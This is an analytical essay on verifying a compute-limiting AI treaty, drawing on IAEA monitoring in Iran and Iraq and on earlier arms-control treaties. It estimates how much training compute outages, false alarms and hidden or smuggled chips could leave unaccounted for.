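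Inspectors returned to the undamaged facilities between August 2025 and February 2026. At two of them in Tehran, they confirmed that, as of late December, nobody was extracting plutonium or uranium from used fuel. The visits stopped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, and by June the IAEA could no longer confirm that no extraction was taking place at the two facilities. Since those attacks, Iran has let inspectors into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

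The situation had not improved by late November 2026. On November 13, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is weaker than finding that it had, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Five days later, Grossi told the agency's board that it had lacked continuity of knowledge over the uranium for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

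### A procedure for data centers

The Iranian case suggests what a compute treaty should require in an outage. The time limits below are illustrative.

1. Detect the gap. Each instrument sends the inspectorate a signed status message every minute, in which time the example site could perform about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the messages stop, or the data turn out to be false, the gap begins at the last data that both sides accept as authentic. If someone covered a camera on Monday and nobody noticed until Thursday, the gap began on Monday.
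2. Start backup monitoring. A second instrument with its own power supply takes over, or guards from both sides watch the door until one arrives. The backup limits the length of the gap but can't show what happened before it started.
3. Notify the other side within an hour. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a report "without delay" after an incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material. The IAEA reminded Iran of this in November 2025 and was still waiting for the report a year later, so a compute treaty should give a deadline in hours.
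4. Preserve stored data. Nobody opens or moves the failed device until both sides are present, and they put its memory under two seals. An encrypted copy in another building would protect the recordings from a fire or an explosion like the one at Karaj. It wouldn't help if the host held the only key and refused to use it.
5. Calculate the most that the host could have done during the gap, using records from instruments that kept working.
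6. Check the site physically. Inspectors check a random sample of servers, as on an ordinary visit, trace the cables around the taps, and test the instruments.
7. Set a new baseline. Both sides sign a dated record of the chips, cables and seals, and continuity of knowledge starts again from that date.
8. Record what remains unknown. The inspectorate keeps a running total of unexplained computing from every gap, because a host can save a half-trained model at the end of one outage and resume training in the next. Twelve outages of two hours each would give the example site enough time for 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

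For the fifth step, inspectors first need to work out what the failed instrument was monitoring. If only the dock camera failed, the network taps still recorded the computing, and the main uncertainty is whether chips left the building. If the taps failed, the chips may all be in place, and the uncertainty is what they computed.

### How much computing a ten-day gap could hide

Suppose every instrument at the example site fails for ten days. The site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and ten days is 864,000 seconds:

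4 × 10¹⁹ × 864,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough for three training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35 times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate assumes that the chips sustain 40% of their top speed, which is realistic for a large run but isn't a physical limit. At top speed, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors can lower this bound if an independent power meter kept running. The chips can draw 70 megawatts, or 16,800 megawatt-hours in ten days. If the meter recorded 10,080 megawatt-hours, which is 60% of that maximum, the bound falls by the same proportion, from 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁵. Inspectors shouldn't subtract any power for idle chips, because the host could have switched off unused chips and run the others at full speed.

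Traffic records can lower the bound further. If the boundary taps also kept working, auditors can use their fingerprints to confirm how much ordinary customer work the site did. They then subtract the electricity that this work needed:

unexplained FLOP = maximum FLOP in the gap × (metered energy − energy for confirmed work) ÷ energy at full load

If the confirmed work needed 8,400 megawatt-hours, 1,680 are left, or 10% of the maximum. Subtracting energy is safer than subtracting FLOP, because chips usually perform fewer operations per kilowatt-hour when serving customers than when training a model.

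| Surviving evidence | Finding | Unexplained computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chips could have run at full load for ten days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Power meter | The chips used 60% of the maximum energy | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Power meter and boundary taps | Confirmed customer work explains all but 10% of the maximum | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Power meter with hourly readings | The host switched the chips off after six hours | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

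Even with both kinds of record, the busy site could have exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all but 2.9% of its capacity. A meter that reads 1% low would use up a third of that margin. Chips can also do more computing per kilowatt-hour when they run below full speed, so the inspectorate needs to test how efficient they can be. If the host could gain 30% in efficiency this way, the bound from the power meter alone would rise from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

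Taps between groups of chips could provide a more useful limit. Suppose the site is divided into groups of 256 chips and the taps recorded almost no traffic between groups during the ten days. One group working alone could have performed at most 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. The total unexplained computing might still be large, but the host could hardly have combined it into one ordinary training run. It could have used the groups separately for smaller jobs, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

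None of these calculations limits what left the building. If the boundary taps were down, the host could have sent out a finished model.

### Faults, maintenance, disasters and obstruction

An outage leaves the same computing unexplained whether a technician tripped over a cable or an official ordered it cut. Inspectors should therefore start the procedure immediately and leave disputes over intent for later. The cause affects how long repairs should take and who should pay for them.

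Maintenance is the easiest case because both sides can plan for it. The host announces the work, and the new device starts recording before anyone switches off the old one. A full memory card should never cause a gap in the recording, but in 2021 the IAEA had to negotiate with Iran to replace the cards in its cameras.

A fault usually affects one device, or several that share a power supply. Records of past breakdowns help inspectors judge whether the latest one is unusual. If a type of camera normally fails once in five years and three of them fail at the same door in one week, the failures are unlikely to be a coincidence.

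A disaster may destroy the chips along with the instruments. If a flood cuts the site's electricity, the upper limit on computing done during the outage may be small, but counting the chips becomes difficult. Suppose a fire destroys a hall with 5,000 chips and inspectors can identify the remains of only 4,000. The other 1,000 may have burned beyond recognition, or someone may have removed them before or after the fire. The inspectorate should keep them on its list of missing chips.

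Deliberate obstruction is easiest to recognize by what the host does after the gap begins. A host that removes working instruments or turns away the repair team is prolonging the gap, whatever caused it. Iran blamed Israel for the attack at Karaj, but Iran took down the remaining cameras and delayed their replacement.

War makes this harder to judge. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, and it also worried that information about its program might be misused (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). These fears are understandable after two rounds of strikes, and a government might likewise hesitate to tell a rival exactly where its surviving chips are. The IAEA holds that Iran may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances,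 while Iran, according to Rauf, has argued that its agreement has no provisions for wartime. A compute treaty should have some, such as allowing inspectors from a neutral country to stay, or requiring damaged sites to remain switched off until inspectors return.

### Spares, deadlines and suspension

Spare equipment is probably the cheapest protection. If two devices each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about half a minute a year. The parties could examine spare cameras and taps in advance and store them at the site under both parties' seals. This doubles part of the equipment bill, and each side has to make sure the other hasn't tampered with the spares.

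Repair deadlines should depend on how fast a site could violate the treaty. A site with 1,000 chips needs 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a technician could arrive the following week. At the example site, repairs would have to take less than seven hours, which is possible only if trained people and spare parts are already nearby. A uniform 24-hour deadline would be needlessly strict for the 1,000-chip site and would allow 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the example site.

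If nobody can meet the deadline, the host could suspend operation until monitoring returns. Inspectors would then have to verify only that the chips are off. If the host switched off the example site within six hours, the unexplained computing from that outage would stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. The IAEA likewise asked for no production without cameras at Karaj, but that was only a request, and a compute treaty would have to make suspension automatic.

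Suspending operations at the example site would cost $4.8 million a day, or $48 million for ten days, assuming for illustration that an hour on one chip is worth $2. Customers, possibly including hospitals, would also lose services they depend on. And the inspecting side could shut down a rival's data center by sabotaging its own monitoring equipment there. The inspecting side should therefore pay for outages that its equipment causes, and either side should be able to install an approved spare and restart the site.

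A partial suspension would be less disruptive than a full one. The host could unplug the cables between groups of 256 chips while guards from both sides watched. Each group could keep serving customers with models that fit within it, but a large training run would have to stop. The guards would need to stay until the monitoring taps were working again, because someone could plug the cables back in within minutes. If the host refused to admit the guards, it would have to switch off the whole site.

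## Resolving anomalies through consultation and follow-up inspection

Even instruments that work properly create work for inspectors, because someone has to explain their alarms. An *anomaly* is an unexplained observation that doesn't fit the host's declaration, such as a server leaving the building without a work order. Most anomalies will have innocent causes, and the inspectorate has to resolve those quickly. But if it accepts excuses too easily, the host will learn which ones it could use to hide a violation.

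### Ten thousand alarms a year

Suppose a treaty covers 500 sites with 20 sensors each, and each sensor gives one false alarm a year. That would be a good sensor. If it ran one test an hour, it would be wrong once in 8,760 tests. The inspectorate would still get 10,000 false alarms a year, or 27 a day. If there is also one real violation a year, and the sensors have a 90% chance of catching it:

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (10,000 + 0.9) ≈ 0.009%

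About one alarm in 11,000 would be a real violation. An analyst who handled 2,000 alarms a year would see one roughly every five and a half years, and by then would probably be in the habit of closing cases. The inspectorate could plant simulated violations among the alarms to test whether its analysts still notice them.

Two alarms close together are much stronger evidence of a violation than one. If false alarms are independent, two sensors at the same site will give false alarms within an hour of each other only about 22 times a year across all 500 sites. In practice, a thunderstorm or a dip in the power supply can set off several sensors at once, so inspectors would have to rule out common causes before treating a pair of alarms as strong evidence.

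### From an alarm to a finding

The table lists a sequence of checks for the example site, whose 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. The deadlines are illustrative, and smaller sites could have longer ones. The last column is based on the assumption that the first check resolves 90% of false alarms and each later check resolves 75% or 80% of those that remain.

| Step | Deadline after the alarm | Evidence that closes the case | False alarms reaching this step each year |
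|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cross-check | 5 minutes | Independent instruments show that the suspected event didn't happen | 10,000 |
| Question to the operator | 1 hour | A work order filed before the alarm, consistent with the other instruments | 1,000 |
| Extra records | 4 hours | Logs and traffic that match their fingerprints and account for the chips | 200 |
| Targeted visit | 24 hours | A physical check that finds a harmless cause | 50 |
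| Joint technical review | 7 days | Engineers from both sides reproduce the fault on the same equipment | 10 |
| Political consultation | 21 days | The host accepts a remedy, and inspectors confirm that it has carried it out | 2 |
| Finding | 30 days | The treaty's governing body records a fault, a violation or an unexplained event | 1 |

A door sensor might report, for example, that a server left at two in the morning. If the camera shows an empty corridor, the inspectorate closes the case within minutes. If it shows a technician with a trolley, the inspectorate asks the operator, who may point to a repair order from the previous afternoon. An order written after the alarm would be much weaker evidence. The operator can then supply the server's serial number and traffic records, which should show its traffic stopping when the technician unplugged it. If the records show the server still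 working an hour later, inspectors examine the rack in person.

At each check, inspectors may also close a real case by mistake. If a real violation has a 5% chance of being dismissed as harmless at each of the first five steps, the overall chance of catching it falls from 90% to about 70%. In return, about a quarter of the cases that reach political consultation would be real, compared with one in 11,000 of the original alarms. Inspectors could catch some of the missed violations by reopening a random 1% of closed cases each year and examining them without relying on the first explanation.

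The targeted visit and all later steps have deadlines longer than the seven hours the example site would need to break a 10²⁴ FLOP limit. If the inspectors can't resolve the anomaly from records within four hours, the host should therefore have to split its chips into small, disconnected groups, as it would during a long outage, until the inspectors finish. If there were 50 such cases a year across all sites, an honest site would have to do this about once a decade.

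### What existing treaties provide

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance should first try to settle the matter with that state directly. The other state has ten days to answer, and its reply must explain how the information it provides resolves the doubt, so it can't simply hand over documents.

The doubting state can also send its question through the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the other state again has ten days to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the evidence and write a factual report, and the doubting state can ask for a special session of the Council. If the doubt is urgent or remains 60 days after the request, that state can ask for a special session of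 all member states.

The first answer could take 12 days, long enough for the example site to complete four training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a commentary on part of a draft AI treaty, borrows the convention's procedure but cuts the ten days to five and acknowledges that even five may be too long. Five days is reasonable for a dispute over what a clause means, but much too long for finding out, for example, which job a rack was running last night, which an operator with decent records can answer in an hour.

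The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission for such questions under START I. The treaty's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* (1991) allowed either side to call a special session over an urgent concern and propose a "visit with special right of access" to the place in question. The other side had seven days to respond and could postpone the meeting by up to ten days. The session could then last 30 days, so if a state proposed to meet a week after its request, the talks might not end until day 47. The visit also required the other side's agreement. If the two sides agreed on a visit, they could skip the session, which let a host with nothing to hide resolve the concern sooner.

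New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a US State Department fact sheet, describes its power to resolve compliance questions and to make technical changes to the protocol that don't affect either side's substantive rights. Its predecessor under START I had used the same power on matters such as how inspectors confirm the dimensions of a missile's first stage. This power would be especially important in a compute treaty. If one model of sensor produced a third of all false alarms, the commission could change the sensor's settings without asking the US Senate to approve an amendment.

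The New START commission had to meet only twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. A compute treaty's commission would need some engineers on call every day. The two New START parties kept the commission's discussions confidential unless they agreed to release them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Council, by contrast, tells all members about every request for clarification. Confidentiality makes it easier for a host to admit that a technician made an embarrassing mistake. But in a treaty with more parties, the others might reasonably suspect that the two big powers were using it to forgive each other's violations.

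New START inspectors could also deal with small doubts on the spot. They could record an ambiguity in the inspection report, and the host could add its explanation to the same document, so both governments started from the same account of what the inspectors had seen.

Under its standard agreement, the IAEA can follow up on an anomaly without an accusation from another state. It can ask the state to clarify its reports, and if the explanations and routine inspections still don't give it enough information to do its job, it can seek a *special inspection*. This may extend to places that routine inspectors can't enter, but the agency must consult the state first, and the state must agree to the additional access. The agreement has a separate procedure for disputes in which action by the state is essential and urgent.

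### Fault or violation?

Any such procedure eventually has to deal with what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A mismatch between an auditor's recalculation and the host's record could mean that the host lied, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or that the auditors' software misjudged an unusual case. The threat of detection deters a host less if it knows it can pass off a violation as a malfunction, but an inspectorate that treats every bug as cheating will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

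Nuclear inspectors face this problem at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, which can't be counted as separate items. They add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they measure. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*, and it is seldom zero because measurements are imperfect. If a plant processed 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and its balance was uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes hiding a diversion in material unaccounted for, or in the differences between what one plant ships and another receives. A compute host could likewise hide forbidden work within the normal error of the power meters.

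Cankaya proposes first testing the system to learn what its typical false positives look like and what causes them. The two sides could run the instruments for some months on equipment they both control and agree on a test for each common fault. For a failed recalculation, they might repeat the work on several machines. If the mismatch disappears, the first checking machine was probably at fault. If every machine gets the same result and it differs from the record, the record is wrong, though a chip may have made the error by accident when it first did the work. One wrong number in a million is more likely to be a fault than a thousand records that all fail in the same hour.

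Governments should agree on the tests for resolving anomalies before the treaty takes effect, because once an alarm has gone off, each government will favor whichever test is likely to support its side.

The two sides could also limit how many false alarms each sensor may give, much like Cankaya's limit on faults during audits. If each sensor averages one false alarm a year, about 37 of the 10,000 sensors will give five or more in a year by chance alone. Five alarms are therefore a reason to replace the sensor without blaming anyone. Eight or more from one sensor in a year would happen by chance only about once a decade across the network, so a sensor that reaches eight should be investigated even if each alarm had a plausible explanation.

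A host that knows the limit is eight faults can stay under it by causing three or four a year, timed for when they are most useful. The inspectorate therefore has to consider what each fault could have hidden as well as how many there were. For example, four minutes of missing data from a taps cabinet matter more than a dozen alarms from a microphone in an empty hall.

Cankaya wants the procedure to reliably determine whether an anomaly was caused by technical error or malice, but leaves the investigation itself out of the draft because it is partly a political question. It seems unrealistic to expect a clear verdict every time. The IAEA still doesn't know what happened to the missing camera footage from Karaj. A treaty needs a third verdict, "unexplained", with consequences such as new equipment and a full recount. Otherwise, when the evidence is unclear, the governing body will have to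 either allege malice it can't prove or accept an explanation of technical error it doesn't believe.

### Who has to prove what

The host benefits from every lost record if the inspectorate must prove a violation. Requiring the host to prove its innocence instead lets the inspecting side hold the host in violation because of a faulty sensor, or use each alarm to demand more of the host's secrets.

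Existing practice tends to make the host explain itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection has the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) points out that the IAEA doesn't have to prove that a state has a secret weapons program, and that after a finding of non-compliance, the state must restore confidence.

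For compute, it would be fairer to put the burden on whoever controls the evidence. The host keeps the network traffic, so a missing record should count against it, as it does in Cankaya's design. The inspectorate supplies the sensors, so it should have to show that a sensor was working before relying on an alarm. The burden should also grow with the evidence. One alarm is almost certainly false, so the operator should only have to answer promptly. After two independent instruments and a visit have failed to find a harmless cause, the inspectorate can reasonably expect much more from the host, including disclosures inside a secure auditing room that the host could have refused at the start.

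A compute treaty also needs to define "finding." According to Alvira, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. The IAEA's staff assess the technical facts, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether they amount to non-compliance. In June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant for the first time in nearly two decades, and Israel attacked a day later. Alvira warns that governments can misread a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret bomb program. A compute treaty could reduce that risk by having separate findings for a late answer, a refusal of access and a forbidden training run, each with its own remedy.

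### Automatic triggers and accusations

Somebody also has to decide when a case justifies sending inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that a compute anomaly would lead to an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. They argue that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. They offer no figures, but a small state would understandably hesitate to accuse an ally of the United States or China. The two powers would have less to fear from accusing each other, though either might prefer not to do so in the month before a summit.

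Automatic triggers would also make it harder for officials to ignore inconvenient evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay about the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI development, points out that someone must still judge whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a covert project. In the failures the proposal itself imagines, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warnings away. A rule that inspectors set out for the site within hours of a failed records check gives them less opportunity to do that. The rule also makes the visit less insulting to the host, because nobody has accused it of anything.

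A single alarm can't be enough to trigger an inspection, or the inspectorate would have to send out 27 teams a day. If only alarms still unresolved after the records check triggered inspections, false alarms would lead to about 50 visits a year, or one for every ten sites. The host could still study the rule and keep its violations just below the threshold, so inspectors should also visit a random selection of cases that fell short of it. The inspecting side could also abuse the rule by making its own sensor malfunction whenever it wanted to inspect a particular laboratory. Requiring a second instrument, supplied by the host or a third country, would make this harder.

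States would still need the right to accuse each other of violations, because sensors at declared sites wouldn't pick up evidence such as an employee's report or an intercepted message, and undeclared sites would have no sensors. The Chemical Weapons Convention discourages frivolous accusations by letting its Council consider whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should pay some of the cost. A compute treaty could apply the same provision to visits prompted by an accusation, and charge no one for visits triggered by the agreed rule.

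## Dividing effort between declared sites and the search for undeclared ones

The alarms and follow-up visits described so far cover only sites the host has declared, and neither continuous monitoring nor periodic inspection of those sites can reveal chips hidden elsewhere. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared nuclear facilities before the 1991 Gulf War did not detect a secret weapons program.

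### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. In November 1990 inspectors checked the reactor fuel there and found none missing. But Iraq was also secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. It did some of this work in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and it was installing a much larger, undeclared plant at Tarmiya.

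Foreign intelligence agencies had missed most of the program too. American planners began the air war in January 1991 with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, but they still had to be quick. In June 1991, a team acting on intelligence reached a military site near Fallujah as trucks were driving away with the enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the convoy while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

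After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel for a bomb. The fuel was all still there in November because Iraq had not yet removed it. Moving every inspector from declared sites to the search for undeclared ones would therefore also have been a mistake, because nobody would have been checking that fuel.

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including every building on a nuclear site and any workshop that makes centrifuge parts. The IAEA also gains *complementary access*, the right to visit places outside its routine inspections to check for undeclared material and activities. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, but only two hours for a building on a site that its inspectors are already visiting. It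 can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the state can't provide access to a requested location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighboring location.

The two-hour rule would suit data centers, because an inspector who noticed a locked building beside a declared hall could ask to see it the same afternoon. Environmental sampling has no equivalent for data centers, because servers leave nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall years later. If the host has emptied the room, inspectors may find heavy cables and cooling pipes that look suspicious but don't show what was there, so they need to find the chips themselves.

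### Following the chips or looking for the building

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because a state could hide the buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, with its servers and cooling, needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a small cluster could share a building with ordinary computers. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after two years the same computing power would need only 2.3 megawatts.

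They also give the two reasons in MIRI's summary. The first is that many data centers have nothing to do with AI. More than 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI, and some data centers run classified government networks that no state would want a rival to see. The second is that the chip supply chain is easier to secure, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips.

Satellites are still useful for the biggest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features analysts look for: a very large building with a pale, flat roof, rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and clusters of cooling fans. Images at 50-centimeter resolution can show most of these, and a series of images can show construction progress, but they can't show how many chips are under the roof. The study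 covers mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings with none of these features. Using Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.2 kilowatts per chip, a site just below 50 megawatts could hold about 40,000 H100s.

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Covering a country the size of China once would cost at least $144 million, and someone would have to examine all the images. It makes more sense to start with a tip about a location and then buy images of it.

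A chip account gives inspectors a number to look for, but only if the records are good, and recent experience with export controls is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million *H100-equivalents* (each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

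These figures show how inaccurate sales records can become before a treaty begins, and the first declarations would have to start from those records. They don't show that as many chips would go missing under a treaty, since China had not agreed to report the smuggled chips and American officials could not freely inspect its data centers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an appendix on finding existing chips and bringing them under monitoring. Governments could also start this work now. The Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, recommends that US export officials track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help.

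### People who know about the site

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings as supplements, because a careful state could evade them. Their report describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer has to cover declared work and also rule out hidden clusters. This requirement is probably the report's most useful addition, because it exposes a common gap, which is that a method such as a network tap may work very well at a declared site but can't find another site. A complete tap-based layer therefore also needs something like chain of custody, in which inspectors would check the location and ownership of a random sample of chips from manufacture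 to destruction.

Another approach is to make hidden chips useless. Chips could be designed to run only if they regularly received a digital license, which an undeclared site could not request without revealing itself. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could resist a determined state, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The three layers that depend on people need no new hardware. A secret project requires builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on a project that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be:

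1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

With 50 people, the chance would be only about 40%. The real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. AI systems may also take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could talk. Besides regular interviews, Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers and letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, since employees can report a false declaration only if they know what was declared.

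Hiding a site better can also mean that more people know about it. A state could put a data center underwater, where satellites can't see it, but it might need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and a foreign agency might have a source there. Suppliers of cooling equipment and generators could provide similar leads. Auditors could also notice the spending, since 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $150 million, although a government can hide a payment that large more easily than a company can.

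Much of the search for undeclared sites belongs to national intelligence agencies. States are unlikely to let an international body spy on them, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from its members. Smaller parties to a compute treaty might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This works only while the two remain suspicious of each other and each is willing to share what it finds.

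### Challenge inspections

A tip about an undeclared data center is of little use if inspectors can't visit the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a vote of three-quarters of its members.

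The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The state has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, then up to 72 more to negotiate the final perimeter. It must let the team inside within 108 hours of the landing, and the team can stay for 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree. Under managed access, the state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random.

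Five days can therefore pass between the notice and the search. That may be acceptable for a chemical plant, where pipes are hard to remove and chemicals leave residues, but it would be much too long for chips. In the 24 hours before the state has to log departing vehicles, ten crews each removing a server every half hour could take out 480 servers, or 3,840 chips. After that, inspectors at the perimeter could examine departing trucks but not private cars, which can also carry servers. A compute treaty would need to require the state to stop all traffic as soon as the request arrived and let inspectors in within hours.

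By the end of 2023, more than 26 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, even though OPCW investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018, after Syria joined. Members handled Syria through other kinds of missions. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the host uses the five days to clean up, the inspectors find nothing and the accused state can claim it was cleared. Inspectors could also lose the access they already have. When the IAEA sought a special inspection of two sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

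The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some states, but nobody can measure this effect. Complementary access is a better model for ordinary doubts because, like an automatic trigger, it doesn't require an accusation. Challenge inspections would then be reserved for the rare cases in which a state has strong evidence and is willing to act on it.

### How much compute could escape

*Unmonitored compute* means AI chips that no inspectorate watches, whether hidden, lost or exempt. The absolute number of such chips matters for a FLOP limit, so even a tiny share of the world's stock can be dangerous.

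AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents and predicted that it would grow 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be about 40 million in December 2026. The table's first two rows use this projection, and their times double if the true figure is half as large. The last two rows use a stock of 200 million at the start of 2029, the AI Futures Project's assumption in the scenario it published in 2026. As in earlier examples, each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

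| World stock | Unmonitored share | Unmonitored chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.1% | 40,000 | 72 days |
| 40 million | 1.5% | 600,000 | 4.8 days |
| 200 million | 0.1% | 200,000 | 14 days |
| 200 million | 1.5% | 3 million | 23 hours |

These times assume that one host controls all the unmonitored chips and can use them together, which is too pessimistic. Some chips will be broken, and others will sit in small exempt groups in many countries. If one host could gather only a tenth of the 40,000 chips, it would need about two years. Spreading the work over many sites would slow it only modestly. Scher and Thiergart's example penalty of 30% would lengthen the 72-day run to 94 days.

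The 1.5% and 0.1% figures both come from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of chips, leaving 1.5% untracked. The 0.1% is the optimistic end of the project's 80% confidence interval for unmonitored compute. In the project's scenario, a covert program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the stock, and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days.

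The project isn't very worried by this because it compares the covert program with everyone else. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing open AI research, 200 times as many as the covert program has, so the program should fall far behind unless it also obtains the others' better algorithms. This argument is reasonable under a treaty that lets monitored development continue. It is much less reassuring under a treaty that bans runs of 10²⁶ FLOP altogether, since the covert program could then overtake everyone who complied.

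Judging by the smuggling estimates, 0.1% would be hard to achieve. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as the same forecast implies, the low end of Epoch AI's range was 1.5% of the stock and the median was 3.3%. A treaty with inspectors on both sides should do better than export controls, but reaching 0.1% would mean cutting the median share by a factor of more than 30.

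A larger hidden stock also makes a search less useful, because it shortens the training run and leaves less time to find the site. If the inspectorate has a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden site, it has a 22% chance of finding it during a 72-day run but less than a 2% chance during a 4.8-day run. No realistic search would reliably interrupt the shorter run. However, keeping chips at an undeclared site is itself a violation, so inspectors can start searching the day the chips disappear from the accounts, months before the host has installed them and started training.

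### Where to send the next inspector

Baker and colleagues point out that a host will choose whichever way of cheating is least likely to be caught. Roughly, then:

chance of detection ≈ the lower of (chance at declared sites, chance at undeclared sites)

Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites and 30% at undeclared ones. Ten more inspectors could raise the rate to 95% at declared sites or to 36% at undeclared ones. The two gains are similar in size, but the gain at declared sites achieves nothing against a host that was going to use a hidden site anyway. In the first months of a treaty, the network taps might not be working yet. If inspectors would then catch only 20% of violations at declared sites, the next inspector should go to declared sites.

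Nobody will know these percentages accurately, so it may be easier to compare amounts of computing. If 40 million declared chips have records that explain 99% of their capacity, the unexplained 1% equals 400,000 chips. That is ten times the hidden stock if 0.1% of chips are hidden, but only two-thirds of it if 1.5% are. As a first approximation, the search deserves priority when the unmonitored share is larger than the unexplained share at declared sites. Hidden chips are somewhat more dangerous than this suggests, because taps at declared sites make it harder to combine small amounts of unexplained capacity into one run. A host could also carry out half of a violation at declared sites and half at hidden ones, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each kind of site at half the overall limit.

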